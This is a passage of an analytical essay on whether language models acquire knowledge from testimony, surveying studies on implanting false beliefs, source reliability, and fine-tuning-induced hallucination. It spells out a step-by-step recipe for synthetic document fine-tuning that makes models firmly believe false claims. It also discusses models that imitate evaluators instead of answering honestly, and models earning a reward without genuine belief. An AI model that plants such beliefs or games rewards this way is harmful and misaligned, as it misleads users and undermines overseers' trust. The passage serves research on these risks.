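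Suppose a developer trains a model to answer questions about capitals and rewards each answer that agrees with a gazetteer. The model might learn to give its best guess about the capital, as intended, or it might learn to predict the gazetteer's entry, whatever it believes about the capital. If the gazetteer is right about every country in the training questions, the two possible models give the same answers and receive the same rewards. They differ only on questions about countries that the gazetteer gets wrong, which come up only after training.

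The main theorem generalizes this. It assumes that whoever evaluates the answers makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. If the training method does not distinguish between models that perform equally well in training, it may produce one that imitates the evaluator rather than one that answers honestly. A second theorem covers evaluators who do make mistakes during training. If the mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, such as always taking the largest city for the capital, every fully capable model will imitate the evaluator, because imitation earns more reward than honesty.

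The main theorem shows that a method may produce a dishonest model, but not how likely this is. Real training methods favour some models over others that perform equally well. They may favour simpler ones, for instance, and reporting a best guess could be simpler than modelling both the world and the evaluator's errors about it. Friedl and colleagues also assume that developer and model divide the world into the same variables, and that questions refer to these variables unambiguously. Those assumptions make honesty easier to achieve, so dropping them would hardly help the developer.

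The proof's most important restriction is that feedback depends only on what the model does, so it doesn't cover methods that also reward or penalize internal states. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability for this in future work. Probes are an obvious candidate, but a probe fitted to people's labels faces a similar ambiguity, because a direction for "true" and a direction for "people would call this true" fit the labels equally well wherever people are right.

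Experimenters can check whether a probe merely tracks the opinions of the people who wrote its labels by testing it on sentences those people get wrong. Suppose the labelers all think the capital of Ardenia is still Dorn, but the model has trained on recent reports that the government moved to Velm. If the probe marks Velm as the capital, it isn't simply tracking their opinion. If altering the state that the probe reads also changes where the model sends a letter to the government, there is a good case that the model learned of the move from the reports and believes it.

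## Training on false statements and unreliable sources

Honest reports can teach a model that Ardenia's government has moved to Velm, but dishonest reports might have taught it the opposite just as easily. Training only on true statements can't rule this out, because a careful hearer and a gullible one would both end up believing the truth. Researchers can tell the two apart by training models on false statements and by changing a statement's apparent source without changing the statement.

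### Making a false claim look well established

The usual way to give a model a false belief is synthetic document fine-tuning, which means fine-tuning it on many machine-written documents that all take the false claim to be true. Slocum and colleagues did it in these steps:

1. Describe a world in which the claim is true. The description runs to several paragraphs and includes evidence and consequences. For the claim that traders unconsciously favor prices at Fibonacci ratios, it has an invented discoverer, Elena Marconi, and an invented analysis of 14 million trades. For the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it would have to settle whether a year is still the same length.
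2. Have a language model write tens of thousands of varied documents set in that world, then criticize and revise them. Each is about 500 tokens long.
3. Put the same short tag at the start of every document, and leave the tag out of the loss.
4. Mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Fine-tune a chatbot on the mixture, using the same loss as in pretraining.

Steps 3 and 4 keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. Without them, a model trained on a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS could mention the drug to someone who had asked about careers in healthcare policy. The model learns to associate the subject with the tag, so it brings up the drug after the tag rather than in every conversation. It still treats the story as true when someone asks about it.

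Models typically began to adopt a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Less plausible claims required more documents and more variety among them. When the researchers replaced 40,000 different documents with many passes through 2,000, models adopted the more plausible claims about as well as before, but belief in one absurd claim fell from 80% to 50%.

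### From plausible claims to absurd ones

Slocum and colleagues tried 24 false claims, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B, one claim per model. They sorted the claims by how much the model already knew that counted against them:

| Class | Example | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
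| Within the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of that event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers compared synthetic documents with two methods that take less computation: prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 prompts for each claim, each stating as persuasively as it could that the claim was true, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. AlphaEdit changes a stored association directly in the weights, for instance changing the temperature for baking a cake from "350" to "450".

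Direct editing did badly throughout. It could install one aspect of a claim, but the model didn't connect that aspect with anything else. Each edit links one subject to one object, and a story about drug approvals or golf contracts doesn't fit neatly into such links.

Models given false claims through prompting or synthetic documents wrote software and made estimates that fit those claims, except when a claim was egregious. A model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The fine-tuned models also kept to the false claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although every document was in English, so they had learned more than the English wording.

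Fine-tuned models resisted challenges to the claim more than prompted models did. When the models were told to answer from first principles because their recent training had included something false, fine-tuned models gave up the claim only slightly more often than before, but prompted models gave it up much more often. In debates against a second model, fine-tuned models often argued back and cited details from the invented world, while prompted models often conceded.

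Reasoning for longer didn't consistently weaken a fine-tuned model's belief in false claims either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, which can reason before it answers, and got it to reason for up to about 1,200 tokens while questioning its knowledge. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that people commonly bake cakes at 350°F, but it still answered 450°F. It switched between the false claim and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that nobody has trained such models to question their firm beliefs, so models with that training might do better.

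Egregious claims were the exception. One model used the inverse cube law to solve problems but recognized it as an error in someone else's text. It is unclear whether such a model believes the law. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum that replicates some earlier results with this method, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs, which makes measurement the central problem. On that view, there may be no fact beyond these tendencies about whether the model really accepts the law.

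The scoring would make a model that gave many ambiguous answers look more decided than it was. A separate model classified each answer as fitting the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out those it classified as ambiguous. This bias matters less when comparing methods, since the same rule applied to all of them.

### Looking for any trace of falsehood inside the model

To test whether the models represented the false claims as true, the researchers then fitted an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. For most of the claims, the probe classified the false version as true and the real fact as false. It gave much the same result for prompted models, even though these gave up the claims under pressure, so the probe alone could not show whether a belief would last.

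Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a harder test, in which the probe could use any difference between the true and false claims. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to tell true from false on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. If any single direction in the model's states separated implanted falsehoods from everything true, the probe should have found it.

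A linear probe failed to distinguish most of the false claims from knowledge. It failed for every claim about events after the training data and for three of the five about events within the period the data covered.

The probe's successes don't prove that the model disbelieved the other claims. The synthetic documents used words of surprise, such as "unexpected", far more often than web pages do, and the probe may have responded to this or a similar feature. The true implanted claims were meant to control for this, since they also came from synthetic documents, but those documents may have used fewer such words because their claims were less surprising.

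### Claims in a prompt tag

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a separate training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to produce a single model that would believe anything placed inside a special "facts" tag. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims. They put each claim in the tag before its document and computed the loss only on the document. They then put new false claims in the tag and used the model as a chatbot.

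The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses in which the model acts on the claim and never mentions the tag or prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the original model scored 0.09. Training on 100 claims raised this to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86. Each further gain of about 0.1 required ten times as many claims.

When the original model went along with a claim, it almost always said that the claim came from the information provided, so its low score doesn't mean it ignored the tag. We would usually count this in a human hearer's favor, because someone who answers "the brochure says Velm" has kept track of her source and can reconsider if the brochure turns out to be a joke. The training removed this habit by design. It worked less well on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which acted on about 90% of the claims after training, but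 no more than 20% of the time without citing the prompt.

The beliefs were also easier to dislodge than those from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning. In one test, a user told the model twice that reliable references contradicted the false claim. The trained model still stuck to the claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. In a similar test, models trained on a single claim stuck to it more than 47% of the time.

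To see whether the model privately registered the claims as false, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens. This tool takes the vector h that a model has computed at a middle layer and multiplies it by a matrix J, which approximates how a change at that layer would change the vector at the last layer. The model turns its last vector into a score for every possible next token, so one can do the same with Jh and see which words the middle layer is already pointing toward. The researchers counted how many of the top ten were words like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. These are the averages just after the model had read a claim in the tag:

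| Model | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Trained on tagged claims | 0.013 | 0.010 |

A model trained on one false claim in the ordinary way scored 0.006 on that claim and 0.324 on false claims it hadn't trained on. So the lens detects something about falsehood, and the trained model showed almost none of it for claims in the tag.

The signal may be absent because the model takes the claims to be true, or because training taught it to stop registering falsehood in that position. Some of the results favor the second explanation. When the researchers put plainly false statements in the prompt without the tag, the count was 1.74 for the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained models, so training had weakened the signal for false statements in general. The lens reading also did not predict which claims the trained model would defend, with a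 correlation of 0.03 across 80 claims.

In a further stage, the researchers rewarded the model for acting on a tagged claim without naming the tag. This raised the belief rate, which matched that of ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning on some tests. They warn that the result is harder to trust because they were now directly optimizing for their own measure. A model could earn the reward by not mentioning the tag, while believing the claim no more than before. In an early version, 17% of the responses that earned the reward did not show genuine belief. Friedl and colleagues' theorem supports the same point in general terms, since a reward that depends only on answers can't be used to distinguish a belief from a good imitation of one.

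The tag resembles a source that the model has learned to trust without limit. In training, the document after the tag always agreed with the claim inside it, so trusting the tag always helped predict the text. A mix of sources, some of which help with prediction and some of which don't, is a more interesting case for testimony.

### Learning which source to rely on

The first evidence that models can learn this during fine-tuning came from *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland et al., 2023). The researchers made up 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the fine-tuning text also contained unattributed descriptions that each agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers varied how often these descriptions agreed with TechNews. They then asked GPT-3 what the other 20 chatbots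 did, having given it only the outlets' conflicting descriptions of them.

| How often TechNews was right | Model gave TechNews's account |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

At 75% reliability, a model that copied the proportions in its training text would have sided with TechNews three times in four. GPT-3 did so nine times in ten, which is closer to how a sensible reader would treat two conflicting sources with no other evidence. However, this test only required GPT-3 to recall a description. When the researchers asked models to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive.

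In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023) separated learning about a source from learning what it states. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights in two stages. In the first, the model trained on questions and answers about the aliases and on definitions such as "xyz Cleopatra", each preceded by one of two random strings. Definitions after one string always fit the answers, so xyz would be described as a queen, while definitions after the other string never did. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases for new people, marked by the same two strings.

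The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable string. The strings had no meaning before the first stage, and nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating them differently. The difference was small, but it appeared across 20 repetitions and in several other models.

The loss on the new definitions was nearly the same for both strings. The model had learned to predict the unreliable source's definitions about as well as the reliable source's, but it used the unreliable source's definitions less elsewhere. We would hope for the same from a model trained on a hoax site.

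A little algebra shows how this is possible. Let g_s be the gradient of the loss on a statement, meaning the list of numbers that shows how each weight affects that loss, and let g_q be the gradient for a related question. A training step of size η on the statement changes the loss on the question by roughly

−η (g_s · g_q)

As an invented example, suppose g_q is (1, 0), the gradient for a definition from the reliable source is (3, 4), and the gradient for one from the unreliable source is (0, 5). Both definitions' gradients have length 5, so the model learns each definition equally well from one step on it. But the step on the reliable definition lowers the loss on the question by 3η, while the step on the unreliable one leaves that loss unchanged.

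Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these gradients after the first stage, before training the model on the new definitions. The gradients for definitions with the reliable string did align better with those for the matching questions. This is good evidence for part of the mechanism, though the researchers don't know what produces the alignment.

Two other results make the model look less like a person who has formed an opinion of a source. When the researchers marked some new definitions with a third string that the model had never seen, it named the people behind those aliases even more accurately than it did for the reliable string. The researchers can't explain this, and when the model trained on everything in a single stage, it was more accurate for the reliable string. They also fitted probes to test whether the model, when it answered a question about an alias, still carried any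 sign of which string had marked the definition. The probes found none with the usual word order.

So the source affected what the model learned, but the model seems not to have retained information about the source. This fits Reynolds's prediction that training preserves what people said better than who said it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both 2023 experiments as cases where a model infers a source's reliability as the best explanation of its training text. That may be right about the first stage, but the probes showed no sign of such a judgment later.

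In these experiments, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the fine-tuning text, whether or not it was accurate. If most of a developer's other texts repeated a hoax site's errors, the same process would teach the model to rely on that site.

### Famous names and explicit warnings

Pretraining should already have taught a large model a good deal about whom to trust. Slocum and colleagues tested whether this knowledge affects what the model learns from documents. In one version of their documents, they replaced the made-up people and institutions with famous, credible ones. In a second they used believable fictional ones, and in a third they removed every name and affiliation. None of these changes affected how well models took up the false claims. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents vaguer, so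 the loss of an authoritative tone may not have been the cause.

Three kinds of warning reduced belief only in egregious claims. In one version, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, the notice also identified exactly which parts were false. In the third, it described the document as a fake from "Makebelievistan". Models trained with these warnings believed the more plausible false claims about as firmly as models trained without them.

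The models understood the warnings. When asked whether a document with a warning was trustworthy, they readily pointed to the warning and called the document false. Even without warnings, the original Llama model rated most of the documents as highly synthetic, often nearly as much so as those with warnings, yet it still adopted their claims. After training, models rated documents on their own topic as more realistic than before, and for some plausible claims as more realistic than ordinary web pages. The models thus came to trust the documents after accepting their claims, the reverse of the usual order.

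Training a model on a description of the method did not protect it either. The researchers trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document fine-tuning, and the method then worked just as well on that model.

One instruction did prevent the false beliefs. The researchers fine-tuned a model on conversations in which the chatbot was told to pretend that a set of false claims was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. Placing the same instruction at the top of documents weakened the false beliefs but didn't prevent them in every case. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it answers as itself. If so, models can separate pretence from assertion in training, which the assurance theorists would regard as a start. But this result relied on an explicit order to pretend,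 in a format where the model was already answering someone.

These results seem to conflict with the 2023 experiments, where models learned to discriminate between sources. They most likely learned this because it lowered their training loss. Half the definitions did not match the answers the model had to predict, so treating the two strings differently improved its predictions. In the later experiments, no document about cakes gave the right temperature. The model could lower its loss by learning either "450°F after a warning" or simply "450°F", and nothing in the training text penalized the second. One could test this explanation by adding documents that give 350°F and have no warning. If the model then stayed with 350°F, that would show it can use a warning when doing so lowers its loss.

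Models do respond to sources in a prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that they follow false claims more often when the source seems credible, but *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they hardly adjust to how reliable a source actually is.

### A gullible hearer or a hearer with background knowledge

The results on warnings count against the view that fine-tuning gives models knowledge by testimony. Goldberg and Henderson require a hearer to be sensitive to reasons for doubt. A notice that a document is a deliberate lie is about as clear a reason as one could give, but for most of the claims it had no effect. The gullible Polyanna would also have believed the documents despite the notice. If a model would have believed documents that gave 450°F and were marked as lies, then a belief in 350°F that it learned from honest cookbooks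 would be true partly by luck.

On a more favorable reading, a claim has to fit reasonably well with what a model already knows to become a lasting belief. Models resisted the egregious claims, and resisted them more when there was a warning. Slocum and colleagues could also predict which claims would take hold. Before training, they measured how much probability the original model gave to the false answer relative to the true one in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this measure accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims. The model's own 1-to-10 rating of each claim's plausibility predicted the results less well.

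People filter testimony in much the same way, by checking it against what they already believe. Someone who read thousands of articles saying that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down the LIV tour would presumably believe it. We wouldn't call her gullible, because she has no better way to find out and golfers do turn down contracts.

Such a filter can exist even though a training step makes the largest updates on the statements the model considers least likely, because training on one false statement about physics leaves most of the model's other knowledge of physics intact. The model has learned the inverse square law from planetary orbits, satellites and thousands of worked problems, and it can still use that knowledge when someone asks it to find the mistake in a text. It has learned much less that would contradict a false report about one golfer.

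This also shows that the filter fails against false claims about particular facts that could easily have been otherwise, such as where a government sits or how a committee voted. Models readily accepted such claims, even when their pretraining text had reported the truth. If Ardenia's capital could plausibly be either Velm or Dorn, for example, the filter will let both claims through. The filter does protect a model against claims that conflict with much of its existing knowledge, but people seldom need testimony to settle those. We depend on testimony mostly for the particular facts that the filter can't check.

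More capable models don't seem to be better at rejecting false claims. Among models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger ones believed the false claims at least as firmly as smaller ones, and GPT-4.1 was among the easiest models to convince. Sutradhar and Roger also found that training on a false claim can make a model more credulous about other things. They asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as a river called the Ondari. On average, the original model gave the invented things a 0.8% chance of being real, while models trained on documents about a single false claim gave them 34%. The trained models didn't lose confidence in real things, and they still gave well-known fictions such as Hogwarts only about 6%. The study didn't include models trained on an equal number of documents about something true, so the cause may be the documents' confident tone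 rather than their falsehood.

Both readings are partly right, because whether the models in these experiments accepted a claim depended on how well it fit what they had already learned, and hardly at all on who made it. That is enough on some theories of testimony. A reliabilist would ask only whether plausible claims in the texts a developer chooses are mostly true, and in a good encyclopedia they are. It isn't enough for Fricker, who requires evidence about the speaker, or for Goldberg, if ignoring an explicit warning counts as ignoring a defeater. The best reply to them comes from the 2023 experiments, which show that training can produce some sensitivity to sources. But the models in those experiments were small or are now old, and the sources were random strings and made-up news outlets.

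### How far machine-written documents can stand in for testimony

Synthetic documents have no human speaker, but the evidence suggests that this matters little for learning. When Slocum and colleagues revised a set of poor documents, making them more realistic helped much less than making them more consistent with one another and more direct in stating the claim. Models also learned claims from documents they could recognize as machine-made, so they seem unlikely to reject the same text because a human wrote it.

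A little evidence comes from statements that people wrote. Sutradhar and Roger tried their tag on 50 false claims from two public datasets. One of these, FEVER, consists of claims that people wrote and others checked against Wikipedia, such as the claim that Kuching is a province of Taiwan. A model trained on 4,000 machine-written claims believed about 60% of the claims from the datasets, compared with 76% of new claims from the researchers' own generator. The drop may have little to do with human authorship, because most of the claims in the datasets were wildly implausible. They were also single sentences that people wrote for a test, rather than to tell someone what they believed.

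The larger difference is that synthetic documents agree with one another far more than human writers do. Sutradhar and Roger's last editing step even removed hedges and any hint of the true fact.

Agreement among documents is weaker evidence when they share a single origin. If 40,000 people independently report that bakers use 450°F ovens, they are probably right. In these experiments, one team wrote one false description and had a machine retell it 40,000 times. A human reader who learned this would stop treating the documents as independent reports. Nothing in the training loss makes a model do the same, and the warnings didn't either, even though they effectively told the model about the shared origin.

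However, tests with uniform documents may overstate how readily a model would accept false statements from a human record. A model can learn which source to rely on only if sources disagree and something else in the text shows which of them was right. Newspapers, encyclopedias and their critics often supply such disagreements, but the synthetic documents had none. Nobody has yet settled the question by fine-tuning a large model on real, conflicting reports by people whose track records it could infer, then testing whose claims about something new it accepts.

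## Training on answers that people wrote

Developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot partly by fine-tuning it on questions with sample answers that people wrote. If an answer is "The capital of Ardenia is Velm", its writer has told readers something, so the answer is testimony in the ordinary sense. But fine-tuning trains the model to produce the answer, as the writer did, rather than to respond to it as a reader would. The model may therefore learn to make statements like the writer's without having the knowledge that entitled the writer to make them.

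### A question the model can answer and one it can't

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described this problem in an April 2023 lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, which Berkeley News covered in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to the news site The Decoder, he pictured a pretrained model as a web of stored facts, and said that in fine-tuning the model learns a function that operates on this web and puts the results into words.

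Suppose a writer answers a sample question about the genre of *Star Wars* with "Sci-Fi", a fact the model has already stored. Training raises the probability of "Sci-Fi", and one simple way to do that is for the model to look up what it has stored about the film and state it. The same behavior works for other stored facts, so the model has learned to answer truthfully.

Now suppose the question is what the spin-off film about the character Han Solo is called, and the writer answers "Solo". If the model has never come across this film, it has no stored title to retrieve. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023), in an essay on Schulman's argument, describes two possible results. The model may memorize this one pair, which does no harm but doesn't help it with other questions. Or it may learn a general habit of giving a plausible title when it has none stored. A user who later asks for the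 capital of a country the model knows nothing about will then get a plausible name, stated as confidently as "Sci-Fi".

The writer knew the answer, stated it sincerely, and would count as a good source on every theory of testimony, but her answer can still mislead the model because she can't see what it knows. Schulman expected the same problem when developers train a small model on a larger model's answers, since the larger model knows more. If the writer instead replies "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered, the model learns to withhold what it knows.

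Yoav Goldberg concludes that sample answers can't be enough, and that a model must also write its own answers and receive a score for each. He suggests a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for declining to answer and a strongly negative one for an error. With invented scores of 1, 0 and −2, an answer with probability p of being correct earns on average

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

which is above zero only if p is more than two thirds. A model that maximizes its score will decline to answer when it is less sure than that. The loss on a sample answer contains no such threshold, because it depends only on the words that the writer chose.

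The argument leaves open how often a model learns the general lesson rather than the single pair.

### Whether sample answers teach only a format

Schulman's *Star Wars* case fits a broader view called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023 after training a chatbot, LIMA, on only about 1,000 sample answers. A set that small is very unlikely to have taught the model much about the world. They wrote that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learned almost entirely during pre-training" (quoted in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026). On their view, later training teaches the model which of the many styles in its pretraining text to use with users. A sample answer about Velm would then mainly teach a model how to answer questions about capitals. Jang and colleagues' model succeeded after practice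 on wrong capitals, which is some evidence for this.

Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more fine-tuning than a change of format should require. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* attributes part of this dispute to undefined terms such as "knowledge", and proposes instead to measure the length of the shortest program that gets a given level of performance out of a model. By this measure, pretrained models can already reach strong performance, but training after pretraining greatly shortens the program needed to reach it.

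*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested the hypothesis by giving a pretrained model only the superficial part of what a chatbot had learned. This was enough to make the model's answers safe and inoffensive, but it did worse than the chatbot on school mathematics and on a test about common misconceptions. Models therefore learn more than format at this stage.

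The hypothesis is also wrong about what fine-tuning can do, since Dai and colleagues' models recalled nearly all the new facts they had trained on. It more plausibly describes what usually happens when a model trains on a few thousand varied sample answers, where a fact may appear only once.

### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested Schulman's argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* To find out what a version of Google's PaLM 2 knew, they first asked it many factual questions, repeating each one after different sets of example questions. They called a fact "highly known" if the model always answered correctly and "unknown" if it never did, with "maybe known" and "weakly known" in between. They then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers, varying the share of unknown facts.

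The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the others. As it learned them, it got worse at questions on which it had not trained. The researchers fitted a simple equation to the results:

accuracy = constant + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer in the new format, U is the same share for unknown facts, and accuracy is in percentage points. If half the training facts are known and half unknown, learning the known half adds about 3.7 points, and learning the unknown half then takes away about 4.2. Because the model learns the unknown facts later, a developer can avoid most of this loss by stopping training early. In one comparison, accuracy was 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% when training continued until the model had learned nearly everything.

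The researchers also tried changing the answers to unknown questions to "I don't know". With that change, training for longer didn't reduce accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer, as it had before. We would expect this result if Schulman's argument were right, but it doesn't establish his explanation. The relabelled answers contain no new facts, so relabelling would also remove any harm that comes from storing new facts.

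### Lost facts and similar names

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, think most of the damage is forgetting. They fine-tuned models on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other highly known facts. A Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights first learned the question format and reached 93% on the test facts. As it then learned the unknown facts, its score fell by about 15 points. A model trained only on known facts showed no such drop.

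The researchers then trained only some of the weights. Attention layers move information between the words of a text, while feed-forward layers process each word's vector separately and seem to store many facts.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Old facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
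| All, without any new facts | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers therefore suits a developer who wants the model to learn the format but not the content. If the developer also wants it to learn the content, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one pass, save a copy, and then train on all the facts, adding a penalty to the loss when the model's probabilities move away from the copy's. The model learned almost as many new facts as before (within 1.5 points), and its score on old facts fell by only about 2 points.

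Both remedies also worked with ordinary sample answers. The researchers trained the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and replies. Accuracy on old facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Self-distillation produced a slightly better chatbot than ordinary fine-tuning, and attention-only training produced a slightly worse one.

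To find out why models forget, Kaplan and colleagues taught them that made-up places were in particular countries. Some places had realistic names such as Bergadena, which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. If models go wrong because they learn to answer regardless of what they know, or because they run out of room for facts, both kinds of name should do equal harm. But a million facts with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while up to a million with random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4.

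They also made names of intermediate kinds by replacing one or two tokens of a realistic name with random ones. With 10,000 facts of each kind, the damage rose with the similarity between the model's vectors for the invented names and for real cities, which they measured before training:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
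| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation treats the model as a memory that uses a vector for each place to retrieve its country. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" for Milan changes by roughly

learning rate × effect on the answer "Greece" × (vector for Bergadena · vector for Milan)

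As an invented example, let Milan's vector be (1, 0), Bergadena's (0.8, 0.6) and the random identifier's (0, 1). Learning about Bergadena shifts the model's answer for Milan toward "Greece" by 0.8 times as much as its answer for Bergadena, while learning about the identifier doesn't shift the answer for Milan at all. After enough such shifts, the model ranks "Greece" above "Italy" for Milan.

This is good evidence that interference, rather than a habit of guessing, causes most of the errors on facts the model used to get right. It is much weaker evidence about Schulman's main worry, which concerned questions the model could never answer, because the experiments didn't test those. A model could both lose old facts through interference and learn to make up answers to questions it never could answer. Kaplan and colleagues also note that the lost facts may still be in the weights, even if the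 model can no longer retrieve them.

### Facts a model half knows

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, studied what makes some facts easier to learn than others. They used codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of medical signs in which ataxia is HP:0001251. A model can't work out the code from the word "ataxia", so it can only learn it from text.

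Before training, they asked Llama 3.1 8B for each of the 800 codes 50 times, sampling at random from its likely answers. They counted a code as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right. The model's single most likely answer was right for 2.8% of the codes. They then fine-tuned it on all 800, each in five wordings, for 20 passes through the text. After that, it got 71.9% right.

The model took an average of 2.9 passes to learn codes of which it had latent knowledge, compared with 11.4 for the others. By the end, it had learned 98.4% of the codes with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the rest. Latent knowledge remained a strong predictor of learning after the researchers allowed for how often terms and codes appear in medical articles and databases. At a typical point in training, a code not yet learned was about 2.6 times as likely to be learned next if the model had latent knowledge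 of it. The model learned faster when it had more latent knowledge, needing only about one pass for codes it had got right in at least 10% of tries.

The model even improved on facts outside the training text. The researchers trained it on 400 codes from another list, the Gene Ontology, and tested it on 400 others. After training, it got right 5.8% of the test codes it had previously got wrong, and did so more often when it had latent knowledge of them. The training text didn't contain these codes, so training presumably made some of the model's existing knowledge easier to reach. The 5.8% is a generous count, however, because it includes every code the model got right after at least one of the 20 passes.

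This makes it harder to tell what a model has learned from testimony. If a model half knows that Velm is the capital of Ardenia, two passes through a sample answer may be enough to make it say so reliably. The answer then works more like a reminder, and most of the model's knowledge may come from older texts. A fact that takes eleven passes is more likely to have been learned from the new text. Experimenters studying testimony should therefore check for latent knowledge before training, and a single wrong answer doesn't rule it out.

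### Fitting the answers to the model

If answers beyond a model's knowledge cause hallucinations, a developer could remove those answers from the training data. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares ways to do this with three chatbots of about 7 billion weights. For one task, writing biographies, the researchers trained each chatbot either on the openings of people's Wikipedia articles or on biographies the chatbot had written itself. They split the biographies into individual claims, removed some, and had another model join the rest. One filter kept the claims that agreed with Wikipedia. The other used a probe to read the chatbot's internal states and kept the claims that those states seemed to mark as true. The researchers treat these as the claims the model believes.

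They then asked for biographies of 932 other people. These are the average shares of correct claims:

| Training text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Own biographies, claims chosen at random | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Own biographies, claims that agree with Wikipedia | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Own biographies, claims the probe marks as true | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

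Training on the model's apparent beliefs worked best, even though some of them were false. It also worked best for plot summaries and medical definitions, although the two filters performed almost equally on plot summaries with Llama 2. The researchers kept the training texts equally long, and Mistral declined to answer about as often after training with either filter, so text length and refusal rate don't explain its gain.

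When the researchers used the probe to choose claims from the Wikipedia text, which people had written and the researchers took to be correct, Mistral's score rose from 54.9% to 66.9%. The filtered text contained at least as many claims as the unfiltered text, so the gain seems to have come from which true claims the model trained on.

The probe may not have measured the model's beliefs. The researchers fitted it to labels from a program that compared claims with Wikipedia, so it may have picked up whatever makes a claim likely to be right, such as being about a famous person. The test also covered only people absent from the training text. It therefore measured how truthful a model's statements about other people are after training on a set of biographies, not whether the model learned what the biographies said.

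Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, applied the same idea to answers that volunteers had written for a public project called Open Assistant. They used 3,468 conversations and a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion weights. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

1. Split each answer into claims, and set aside those that need no factual knowledge.
2. For each remaining claim, have a stronger model write five questions about it.
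3. Ask the pretrained model each question twice.
4. Treat the claim as known if at least two of the questions drew an answer that implied it and no more than two drew an answer that contradicted it.
5. Have the stronger model rewrite the volunteer's answer without the unknown claims, or replace it with a refusal if too little remains.

The pretrained model's knowledge included 79.4% of the factual claims, so by this measure about a fifth of the claims in the volunteers' answers were new to it. This gives some idea of how common Schulman's second case is in real sample answers.

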